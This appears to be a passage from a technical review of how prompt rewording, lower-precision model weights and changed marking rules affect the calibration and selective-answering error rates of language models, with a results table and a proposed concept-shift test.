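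| Prompt | Errors with old threshold | Answered with old threshold | Errors with new threshold | Answered with new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.3% | 87% | 7.3% | 87% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90% | 7.8% | 90% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67% | 6.7% | 36% |

Formal wording had little effect, but asking for reasoning raised the error rate to twice the limit. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning prompt spreading out the model's probabilities. That would explain why fewer answers passed the threshold, but not why a larger share of those that passed were wrong. Among those answers, the rate of correct answers at a given score must have fallen. The questions were the same, so this isn't a shift in the inputs. The prompt changed the score function and possibly the answers, so the case falls outside the four types of distribution shift.

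Afrin and Shihab also reworded their judges' prompt, but they fitted new maps each time. Their ranking of methods stayed much the same, which doesn't show that a map fitted with one prompt would work with another. It might not, because with one paraphrase the judge Gemma-2 gave no readable number 59% of the time, so most of its scores were the default of 0.5.

Evidence on model versions has a similar gap. Salem and colleagues stored their models' weights at lower numerical precision, a common way to reduce running costs, and chose a new confidence threshold each time. The error rate stayed below 10%, but Gemma-3-4B went from answering 29% of questions to 6%. Its accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, so its confidence scores had changed much more than its answers. The experiment doesn't show how many errors the old threshold would have allowed.

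A new marking rule is a concept shift if it changes the chance that the same answer to the same question counts as correct. Afrin and Shihab first marked summaries by their overlap with a reference summary and had a small model decide the borderline cases, which made up 65% of the total. When they replaced the model's decisions with a fixed cut-off, only 32.5% of all the summaries kept the same label. For TruthfulQA, a similar change left 80% of the labels the same.

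They used the new labels for both fitting and testing, so they did not measure how a map fitted under one rule performs under the other. Label changes in opposite directions might partly cancel out at a given score, but with two thirds of the labels reversed, a developer would have no reason to trust the old map.

None of these studies measures calibration on questions whose answers changed over time, such as the number of NATO members. A developer could do so by grading the same stored answers against answer keys from two different dates. The questions, answers and confidence scores would be identical, so any change in accuracy at a given score would come from concept shift.
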